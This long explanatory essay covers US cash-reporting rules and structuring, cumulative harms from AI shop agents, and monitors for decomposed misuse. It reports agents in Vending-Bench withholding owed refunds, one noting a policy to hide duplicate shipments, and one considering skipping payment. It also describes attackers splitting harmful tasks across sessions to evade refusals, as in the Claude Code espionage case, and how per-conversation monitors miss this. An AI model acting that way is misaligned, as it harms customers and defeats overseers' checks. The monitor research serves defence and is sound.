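The main American rule on large cash payments starts a new total every business day, whereas auditors carry small errors forward from year to year. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions, which helps investigators trace money from drug sales, tax evasion and other crimes. A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever someone deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. Filing a report doesn't stop the transaction or mean anyone suspects a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that makes them available to investigators.

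The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the equivalent figure for 2023 at about $72,880, so the rule now covers much smaller dealings in real terms than it did at first. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury might raise the threshold, which was still $10,000, and take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

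### What the bank has to add up

Section 1010.313 of the Treasury's regulations, which eCFR's *Aggregation* reproduces, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person, and if either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 during one business day. Without this rule, anyone could avoid a report by paying in $9,000 twice. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank. Deposits made at night or over a weekend or holiday count towards the next business day.

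Suppose a woman has $18,000 in cash and pays it in as two deposits of $9,000. Whether a bank has to report her depends on where and when she does it:

| Where and when she pays in the two halves | Largest total at any one bank | Must a bank file a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Monday, at two branches of one bank | $18,000 | Yes, if it knows both are hers |
| One on Saturday and one on Monday, at one bank | $18,000 | Yes, if it knows both are hers |
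| One on Monday and one on Tuesday, at one bank | $9,000 | No |
| Both on Monday, at two different banks | $9,000 | No |

Banks can't subtract withdrawals from deposits when they work out what to report. If a customer deposits $15,000 in cash and withdraws $8,000 on the same day, the bank has to report the $15,000, even though her balance has risen by only $7,000. This is because the rule is meant to trace cash, and the withdrawal doesn't change where the $15,000 came from.

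The hardest part is linking transactions that should be counted together. If two employees each pay $6,000 of a shop's takings into its account, both deposits are on behalf of the shop, and the bank must add them together. FinCEN once considered a case in which two agents of a licensed business had each handled cash for the same person. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the business knew about both, so it had to file a report. A separate rule for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing what its employees know, including what they learn from examining its records. The rule for banks has no such provision.

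Banks are often unsure whether to add together deposits from companies with the same owner. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of a manual for bank inspectors, tells them to start by presuming that separately incorporated businesses are independent. If one man owns two restaurants and each deposits $7,000 on the same day, the bank doesn't automatically add the deposits together, but it should if it finds that the restaurants aren't really separate, for example because they share staff and an address or one regularly pays the other's bills. GAO listed clearer rules on adding transactions together among the changes that would save banks work.

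The law allowed the Treasury to make customers file reports too, but the Treasury gave the duty to banks alone. That makes sense, because a bank already records every deposit and a criminal is unlikely to keep an honest tally for the government. But each bank sees only the deposits made there. When the woman splits her $18,000 between two banks, neither has to file a currency transaction report, so FinCEN receives nothing it could add up.

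### Why the splitting itself is a crime

Anyone who can spread cash deposits over several days can avoid the report. Someone could deposit $2.5 million in a year without triggering one by paying in exactly $10,000 on each of 250 business days. A longer window would make this harder, but it would also require reports on more ordinary business. A café that takes $2,500 in cash a day is well below the daily limit, but it takes $12,500 in a five-day week. If the limit were $10,000 a week, the café's bank would have to file 52 reports a year.

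In 1986, Congress instead left the one-day window alone and made it an offence, called structuring, to split transactions to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

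According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, a person can commit the offence with any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days, alone or with other people. The total doesn't have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The woman with $18,000 breaks the law in all four rows of the table if she splits the money to avoid a report. This includes the two rows in which the bank files a report anyway, because an attempt is enough. If she is a shopkeeper depositing $9,000 of takings each day, she breaks no law in any row.

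This means two people can make identical deposits and only one of them commits a crime. It can be a crime even if the money is lawful and all the tax has been paid. A computer can calculate the bank's total, which covers only one day's deposits. The offence can involve deposits made over any period, but someone has to work out why the customer made them.

### What the depositor has to know

The leading case on structuring is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and the casino gave him a week to pay. When he came back with $100,000 in cash, a casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees, without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to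 take him round the local banks.

Ratzlaf learned that banks had to report large cash payments too, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of his debt. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, one each, and gave up when staff told them this would require a report. A jury convicted him of structuring. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime.

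Ratzlaf admitted he had split the payments to avoid the reports but said he hadn't known this was illegal. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, and ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had ruled for the government. The Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf, five to four. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority thought this word would add nothing unless it meant that the person knew structuring was a crime.

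The majority also argued that people may split payments for reasons that aren't obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks reports make a tax audit more likely. Someone else might fear a report would attract burglars. The Court compared this with a legal way to avoid an 1862 tax of two cents on cheques for $20 or more. A person who owed $20 could write two cheques for $10 and pay no tax.

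Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nobody could commit this offence by accident. A structurer must already know that the bank has to report large cash payments and must intend to prevent that report. In his view, someone who did that couldn't claim to have had no warning that cash transactions were regulated.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, says that the ruling forced the government to drop many pending cases because its agents hadn't collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. People who had already been convicted began asking courts to overturn their convictions. Congress responded within nine months by removing the word "willfully" from the offence. Since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that a defendant meant to avoid the report.

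To be guilty, a depositor therefore has to know that the bank must report, but doesn't have to know that splitting deposits to avoid a report is illegal. A person can easily learn the first without the second. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

### Looking back further than a day

Because structuring can take weeks, banks also have to look for it over longer periods. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if transactions total at least $5,000 and it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a customer is trying to avoid a currency transaction report. A financial institution asked FinCEN how far back it should look. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) confirmed that banks don't add up deposits from different business days for the currency transaction report,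 but said that they need systems to detect structuring over several days. It set no fixed period, and left each bank to match its monitoring to the risks of its products, customers and locations.

The resulting running account has two parts. The first is a counter that resets each business day and triggers a report at a fixed amount. The second is a log of the customer's transactions, which staff or software search for patterns, much as the statistical tests for small losses do. This search can catch the woman who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, but only if someone judges the pattern suspicious.

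That judgement is difficult. The inspectors' manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. Under the manual, banks should check the account's history and whatever else they know about the customer before concluding that this is structuring. But a bank that fails to report a criminal risks a large penalty, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Banks therefore have a reason to report when in doubt, and FFIEC notes that structuring is one of the suspected crimes they report most often.

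In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators tried to reduce these precautionary reports. They issued guidance telling banks that transactions at or near $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A report is required only if the bank also knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the currency report. The regulators also said that a bank doesn't have to do a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued, or write down why it decided not to file a report.

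The first point seems right, since the law depends on purpose and an amount alone is weak evidence of purpose. The last point makes slow patterns harder to notice. If a bank keeps no note of its decisions, an employee who sees a customer's third pair of $9,900 deposits won't know whether a colleague found a good explanation for the first two pairs. The guidance doesn't stop banks from keeping such notes, and a short one would often be worth the effort.

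### How much use the reports are

Banks and other businesses filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 56,000 a day, according to FinCEN (2025). They also filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports. GAO counted roughly 167 million currency transaction reports over the ten years to 2023 and found that law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of them.

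Few criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, start from a currency report. IRS figures show that 11.7% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3% came from suspicious activity reports and only 9.2% from currency reports, according to the IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026). Currency reports therefore appear to prompt about one IRS investigation in a hundred. Banks file over four times as many currency reports as suspicious activity reports, so a single suspicious activity report is roughly 40 times as likely to start an investigation.

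The currency reports seem more useful once an investigation has begun. In nearly 67% of the IRS's investigations in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report. This doesn't prove the reports helped, because someone who runs a cash business will appear in many of them whether or not they have done anything wrong. But it suggests that investigators mainly use the reports as a searchable log, and that crossing $10,000 is a poor warning sign.

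GAO estimated that if the reporting threshold had kept up with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer currency reports every year since 2014. An earlier GAO report cited FinCEN's estimate that doubling both thresholds would have cut currency reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies worried about losing information they might need later. The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least $30,000 and argues that filing the current number of reports takes staff away from investigating real threats.

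Both sides have a point, because nobody can tell in advance which reports an investigator will need. But the IRS's figures support the bankers' view that reports based on someone's judgement are more useful than those triggered by a fixed threshold.

### A bank that watched too little

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the Bank Secrecy Act and to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring missed transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92% of the total. The bank had excluded whole categories, including most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers between banks. Three groups of money launderers moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

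One man was responsible for over $470 million of this, much of it in large cash deposits. He gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank filed currency reports on his deposits, but hundreds of them didn't name him as the person who brought in the cash. An investigator searching for his name would have missed those deposits, even though the amounts were on record.

Putting the duty on banks works only if they have a good reason to spend money on it. A bank that cuts its monitoring saves money immediately and may not pay a penalty for years. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a law firm's summary of FinCEN's annual review, puts civil penalties for the 2025 fiscal year at over $1.3 billion. FinCEN's $1.3 billion share of the TD Bank penalty fell in that year, so one bank paid nearly all of the total. Such penalties are large but rare, and they come long after the launderers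 have moved their money.

### Seizures from people with lawful money

The laws have also wrongly caught small businesses. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, and in 2013 the IRS seized almost $33,000 from her bank account because she had kept her deposits under $10,000. She told the New York Times that her mother had advised her to do this to save the bank some paperwork. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government gave up its claim to the money after the newspaper reported her story in 2014.

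The IRS could do this because civil forfeiture lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting anyone. As the Supreme Court noted in Ratzlaf's case in 1994, forfeiture for structuring had never required proof that the owner acted wilfully, so the protection from prison that its decision gave people did not extend to their bank accounts.

In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a review of these seizures. In a sample of 278 investigations from the 2012 to 2014 fiscal years, it found that about 91% concerned money from lawful sources. The owners mostly ran businesses such as restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops. Agents often interviewed them only after taking the money. The inspector general found that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", cases in which the government could seize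 property and settle faster than it could investigate drug traffickers or money launderers.

Many of these owners probably did split their deposits to avoid a report, which is illegal even with lawful money, so the 91% isn't a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. The problem was that Congress had banned structuring to catch people hiding other crimes, and most of the people in the sample weren't. Agents pursued the offence for its own sake because it was easy to find in bank records.

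The IRS said in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing lawful money for structuring, and the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 made this law. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act left the criminal offence unchanged, so someone can still go to prison for structuring lawful money.

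Under these safeguards, a bank can still report a suspicious series of deposits, but the IRS has to find out what the money was for before seizing it. Extra caution seems better placed there than in the bank's monitoring, where it would mean missing more launderers.

### What happens when everyone knows the limit

When a limit is public, people know how much they can do without attracting attention. Ratzlaf chose $9,500 because he knew that banks reported anything over $10,000, and the online shop's customers could do the same if they learned that its assistant approves refunds of up to $50. A bank can spot a row of deposits just below the limit more easily than the same money in random amounts. But some of the people who make such deposits are restaurant owners following their mothers' advice, while a careful launderer can avoid the pattern by varying the amounts.

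If the reporting limit is lowered, people can still split transactions to stay under the new one. In March 2025, FinCEN ordered certain money services businesses near the Mexican border, such as firms that cash cheques or send money abroad, to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the minimum to $1,000 that September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). In July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against enforcing the $200 order, according to Financial Services Perspectives. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) says the $1,000 version now covers parts of eight counties and runs until 1 March 2027.

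Someone with $4,000 can stay below this lower limit by splitting the money into five payments of $800. FinCEN evidently expected this, because in its March 2026 order it encouraged businesses to report transactions that seemed arranged to avoid the $1,000 threshold. The businesses therefore have to look for splitting among much smaller payments, where far more customers are simply sending money home or cashing a pay cheque.

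## What cumulative harm do AI agents do when nobody is misusing them?

An agent can lose money through small concessions even when nobody splits anything to avoid a limit. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Anthropic's AI model, Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a chat channel. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money.

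Customers talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and other people then used those codes to get their own prices lowered. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, and one employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers.

Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $3. The discount cuts the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so every sale still makes money. But if the shop sells 200 drinks a week and pays $100 for restocking, the discount turns a weekly profit of $100 into a loss of $50.

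The shop's full history would not fit in Claudius's context window, so Anthropic gave it a tool for keeping notes on things like the current balance and expected cash flow. Claudius therefore had somewhere to keep an account. When the employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but despite having the notes, it was offering them again within days.

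The small concessions hurt the shop less than a large purchase of metal cubes, which caused the steepest fall in its value. Claudius had quoted prices without doing any research, and it priced the cubes below what it had paid. An agent that can see an item's cost can catch that mistake in a single sale, without a running account.

### What better tools changed

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a database of customers and orders, a way to set itself reminders, and a stock list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Anthropic also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business grew to three cities.

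Anthropic says the procedure was one of the most effective changes and compares such rules to institutional memory. A checklist preserves the lesson of past losses without recording the losses themselves, so even a stateless agent can follow one. But the results don't show how much each tool contributed, because several things changed at once, including the model and the customers, who were getting tired of haggling.

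Adding a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager was less successful. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

Suppose the shop gave away $500 a month in discounts, $100 in refunds and $100 in store credit. If the amounts changed in the same proportions as the numbers, they would become $100, $300 and $200. A counter for discounts would show a fall of 80%, but the total given away would fall only from $700 to $600. An account of concessions has to cover every form they can take, because the agent can cut one form and increase another.

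Cash kept a running account of revenue, but revenue can rise while profits fall. It also made arithmetic errors. One message reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 to go, which is $63.55 too low. Ordinary software would have subtracted correctly, so it seems better to have software calculate the totals and let the model read them.

### A café and a shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Google's Gemini model, with people serving the customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reported that after about a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on one-off setup costs. The agent, called Mona, had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the likely cause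 was that old orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, leaving the agent without any information about them.

A list of past orders would have helped with the napkins, but not with mistakes made on a first order. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of one such mistake, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. For supplies, as for the haulier's slab, checking what is there would be better than relying on a list. The baristas started their own record, a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases.

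In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) said the café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs while Gemini ran it. The company then put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in charge, and the losses seemed to level off. Petersson warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since Gemini had run the café during the unusual weeks of launch publicity. The café still wasn't profitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

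That cost is a cumulative harm, because it adds up from messages that each cost little. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna runs on Claude models. According to Petersson's figures, the shop made 512 sales worth $17,194 from March to June 2026, and the model cost $15,744. That is about $31 of computing per sale, and it left $1,450 towards stock, wages and rent. An agent that judges each message separately will probably decide every time that it is worth sending, so its account should include its own running costs.

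At the same shop, an employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action over the employee's contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

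Luna evidently knew about the lateness, since it gave the warnings, but it had lost the rule for when lateness became too much. A running account therefore has to show the agent both the total and the limit, and something has to prompt the agent to check them, as a human did in this case.

### A year of business in simulation

Real shops are hard to compare, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It pays $2 a day for the site and has tools for notes and reminders. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries can be late, and customers ask for refunds.

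The scores have risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives average final balances of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $11,182 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.7 reached $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 had finished with $35. These balances are still far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

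Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and bought stock at good prices. The steady tool use suggests that an agent's performance no longer has to decline over a long run. Getting good prices has little to do with memory, so a low score doesn't prove that a model keeps poor accounts.

A high score can also hide cumulative harm to someone else. Petersson shows Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning after it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't send it. The model wavered, noting that the amount was small but that "every dollar counts". If an agent does this to a thousand customers, it keeps $3,500 that it owes them. Its balance is an accurate running account of the owner's money, but it records the unpaid refunds as profit and leaves out the customers' losses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*,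 Claude Opus 5 set a record score at the time while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

An agent's notes can lead it to repeat a bad act. Andon Labs found that when a supplier sent Grok 4.7 duplicate shipments, the model wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide them. A model without notes would have had to decide each time and might sometimes have chosen better.

These models may behave differently with real people. Petersson describes how one of them, Claude Fable 5, considered skipping a payment because the customers were only simulated. The refusals are therefore evidence that a profit target can reward small harms, but weaker evidence of how often a deployed agent would commit them.

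### Long conversations

A conversation can also go wrong gradually. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. One of its examples was someone who has gone two nights without sleep and feels able to drive around the clock. OpenAI said the model might respond with curiosity and so reinforce the idea, when it should explain the danger and suggest rest.

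A long chat would carry more risk than a short one even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable. If a model handles each difficult message properly 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure over 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If reliability falls to 98%, the chance rises to 87%. One poor reply may do little harm, so it matters more whether later replies correct it or build on it.

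The model can read the earlier replies in a long chat, so in principle it can detect the drift. But if it compares each reply only with the one before, every step will look small. It could instead check how its next reply would look to someone reading the whole conversation for the first time. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had chosen because failure was likely.

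When the person opens a new chat, the model may no longer have the earlier text. OpenAI said in its August statement that it was researching how to keep the model's behaviour consistent across conversations, so that a serious warning sign in one chat would still affect its replies in the next. In the driving example, the model would need only a note that the person had already missed two nights' sleep, not the whole transcript.

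*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, even outside emergencies, AI agents can have effects over weeks or months that don't show up when each interaction is checked on its own. For example, people's own choices can gradually narrow as they hand over more decisions. This is plausible, but the paper bases its argument on earlier work and doesn't measure how common these effects are.

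### A small error in a billion conversations

Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in one conversation in a million. Over a billion conversations, it would make about 1,000 mistakes. If a million copies each handled 1,000 of those conversations, each copy would have about a 0.1% chance of making a mistake. About 999,000 copies would make none, and nearly all the rest would make a single mistake that looked like bad luck.

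If an update makes the mistake ten times as common, there will be 10,000 cases, but 99% of the copies will still never have made it. Someone who can search ten million conversations at once will expect to find 100 mistakes instead of 10, an increase that is easy to notice. Testing before release is less likely to help, because it takes about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million mistake even once.

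A slight bias is hard to detect from one copy's conversations. Suppose a town has two equally good bakeries and an assistant recommends the larger one 52% of the time. Over 100 conversations, the bias gives the larger bakery two extra recommendations on average, while chance typically moves the count by five. Over a million conversations, the larger bakery gets about 40,000 more recommendations than its rival, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 1,000. Hu and colleagues warn that small biases can compound across a population in this way.

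They define a party's contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = chance of the harm as things happened − chance of the harm without that party's decisions

If the small bakery closes, removing any one recommendation barely changes this figure, though removing all the model's recommendations might save the business. The formula gives a useful answer here only if the "party" is the company that made the model, rather than one copy in one conversation.

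Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. A one-in-a-million error may be one that the model makes every time it gets an unusual question that one person in a million asks. No copy would learn this by keeping its own count, but a single change to how the model answers that question would prevent all 1,000 cases.

### One rule for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants the model to behave, recommends a way to choose responses without relying on memory. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, the constitution suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them.

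Suppose a million people ask a model how to open a jammed padlock on a shed. For 999,000 of them it is their own shed, and the advice saves each of them $20, or about $20 million in all. The other 1,000 are thieves, and the advice lets 100 of them each steal $500 worth of tools that they couldn't otherwise have taken. The model should answer, because the $50,000 of harm is much smaller than the savings.

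But if one sender in a million could use an answer to do $1 billion of damage, and the others would still gain only $20 each, the agent should refuse them all, because each answer would have an expected harm of $1 billion / 1 million, or $1,000. The constitution likewise holds that some requests are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and that others are fine even if most senders mean harm.

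This is close to Kagan's argument about expected shares, with the advantage that the copies don't have to communicate. They all face the same question and can reach the same answer, so they don't need a shared counter that could go wrong. The same reasoning would also have helped Claudius. A 25% discount seems affordable as a favour to one employee, but Claudius could have asked who else might ask for one. Nearly all its customers might, so the favour was in effect a general price cut.

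The method controls averages, which a policy can do without memory, so it suits the padlock and bakery cases. A model that chose between the bakeries at random would send each about half the customers without keeping a tally. But a rule sets only the harm per conversation. If the number of conversations triples, so does the total harm, and no copy of the model can detect the increase from its own conversation.

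The estimates behind a rule can also go out of date. Refunding every plausible complaint worked for the online shop until people learned it did this, and no single message showed the change. Someone has to count complaints across conversations and update the rule.

### When the right answer depends on one person's past

The method works worst when two people send the same message but need different replies because of what came before. Suppose 990,000 people ask an assistant once a month to make a small personal decision, and another 10,000 ask every day. The daily users are 1% of the people, but in a 30-day month they send 300,000 of the 1,290,000 messages, or 23%. The assistant should therefore imagine the range of messages, not just the range of people, or it will give heavy users too little weight.

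Now suppose that encouraging people to decide for themselves is worth $5 per message to the daily users, who are losing the habit, and costs everyone else $1 per message in annoyance. If the assistant encourages everyone, the gain is $1.5 million a month and the cost is $990,000, so the best single rule produces a net benefit of $510,000. An assistant that kept a count of each person's recent requests could identify the daily users, encourage only them, and produce the full $1.5 million.

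The assistant can sometimes ask about the user's history instead of keeping a record. If someone writes that they slept badly and wants to know whether to drive to work, the best policy for all such people may be to ask how they slept on the previous nights. This reply works whether the person has had one bad night or five, because their answer supplies the missing history. But people may not notice a gradual change, and some have a reason to leave out part of the history.

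## Can harm split across many requests be caught by judging them together?

Some people deliberately leave out part of the history. Someone who wants help that an AI service would refuse can split the task into parts that are each acceptable on their own, request them separately, and then combine the answers. This is called task decomposition.

Most people who split a project across several requests mean no harm. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate chats. None of the questions mentions a robot, but the answers together help to build one. A harmful project can be split the same way. When Liao and colleagues broke 600 harmful aims into neutral questions, the eight models they tested answered about 90% of the questions without any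 refusal.

To catch harm split across many requests, a monitor needs some record of what people have asked and a way to tell which requests belong together. A stateless monitor can't catch it by judging each request more carefully, because other people send the same request for harmless reasons. A counter doesn't help much either, because the harm comes from the combination of requests rather than an amount.

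### A campaign pieced together from separate sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

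The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. It also tracked each attack's progress and collected the results across sessions. The attackers therefore had a running account of the whole operation, while the copies of Claude doing the work saw only their own parts.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because the activity went on for so long. It spent the next ten days working out the full extent and banned accounts as it found them. Such an investigation can't undo a break-in that has already succeeded, so researchers have tried to build monitors that connect the requests while they are still arriving.

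### Reading the whole conversation

A split task is easiest to judge as a whole when all its parts appear in one conversation, because they are already grouped together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) presents DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

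The paper's remedy is a small language model that judges each new request together with the ones before it. With carefully written instructions, this monitor defended successfully in 93% of cases. It did better than both OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and the safety-checking model Llama Guard 4, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) tested general-purpose models as monitors on 50 agent tasks. Their accuracy in judging whether the user meant harm reached 86% at best, and it fell sharply when the series also contained unrelated harmless tasks. Better instructions didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't necessarily better monitors. The DecomposedHarm monitor stayed accurate even when the researchers added many unrelated tasks. The DecomposedHarm result is stronger evidence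 because it comes from a much larger collection of tasks, but a monitor may do worse on other kinds of task if its designers wrote its instructions with one collection in mind.

Remembering earlier requests therefore seems easy and effective when the requests are already linked. But a record that lasts only as long as the conversation will miss a task split across different chats.

### Remembering one user's most suspicious requests

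A service can instead keep a record for each user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used AI to get remote jobs under false identities. Requests for a cover letter or for help with an interview question are ordinary, and the fraud appears only when someone looks at them together.

A list of only the user's latest requests leaves out too much to catch harm spread over a long period. Suppose someone sends 400 requests in a month, and six of them, scattered through the month, are parts of a harmful task. A list of the latest 50 will contain 6 × 50/400 = 0.75 of them on average. The 2025 paper proposes keeping the 30 requests that looked most suspicious when they arrived, however old they are. This record can hold all six if each looked at least slightly more suspicious than most of the user's other requests.

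A language model then reads the 30 requests together and decides whether the user is a threat. The paper scores each monitor by how often it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. The larger of two models scored 0.71 without the record and 0.86 with it. The smaller model, which the researchers had already trained on similar attacks, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the model can reason about the record.

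This record is a compromise between a counter and a log because it keeps only a few individual requests. Its false alarms still rise considerably when harmful requests are a small share of what a user sends. The service also has to trace all of a person's requests to one stable account, but anyone can open a second one.

### Reading across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related requests from any account. They first tested a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within a conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread across several.

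The new monitor first gives each request, along with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. To group the request with similar ones, it then turns the text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists, and compares this list with the average of each existing group. The request joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every past request.

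The monitor scores each group by keeping its most suspicious entries, without duplicates, and adding up the highest scores. Suppose it refuses any single request that scores above 0.9 and reviews a group when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. If five accounts each send a different request that scores 0.45, every request passes on its own, but the monitor reviews the group because the total is 2.25. Brown and colleagues also require several entries to reach a minimum score, so that one very suspicious entry can't push a group over the limit.

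In the last step, the monitor escalates the case to a language model, which reads the new request with the group's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow the request. The model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. The monitor also escalates any single request that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to refuse. Few requests need this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

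The cumulative sum test for the shop's refunds also combines many weak signals into a strong one. But this monitor has to infer which requests to add together, because they don't all belong in one total as the shop's refunds do.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on split-up security exercises mixed with harmless conversations from coding and web agents. A campaign here means all the requests that belong to one attack, and it counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of them:

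| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

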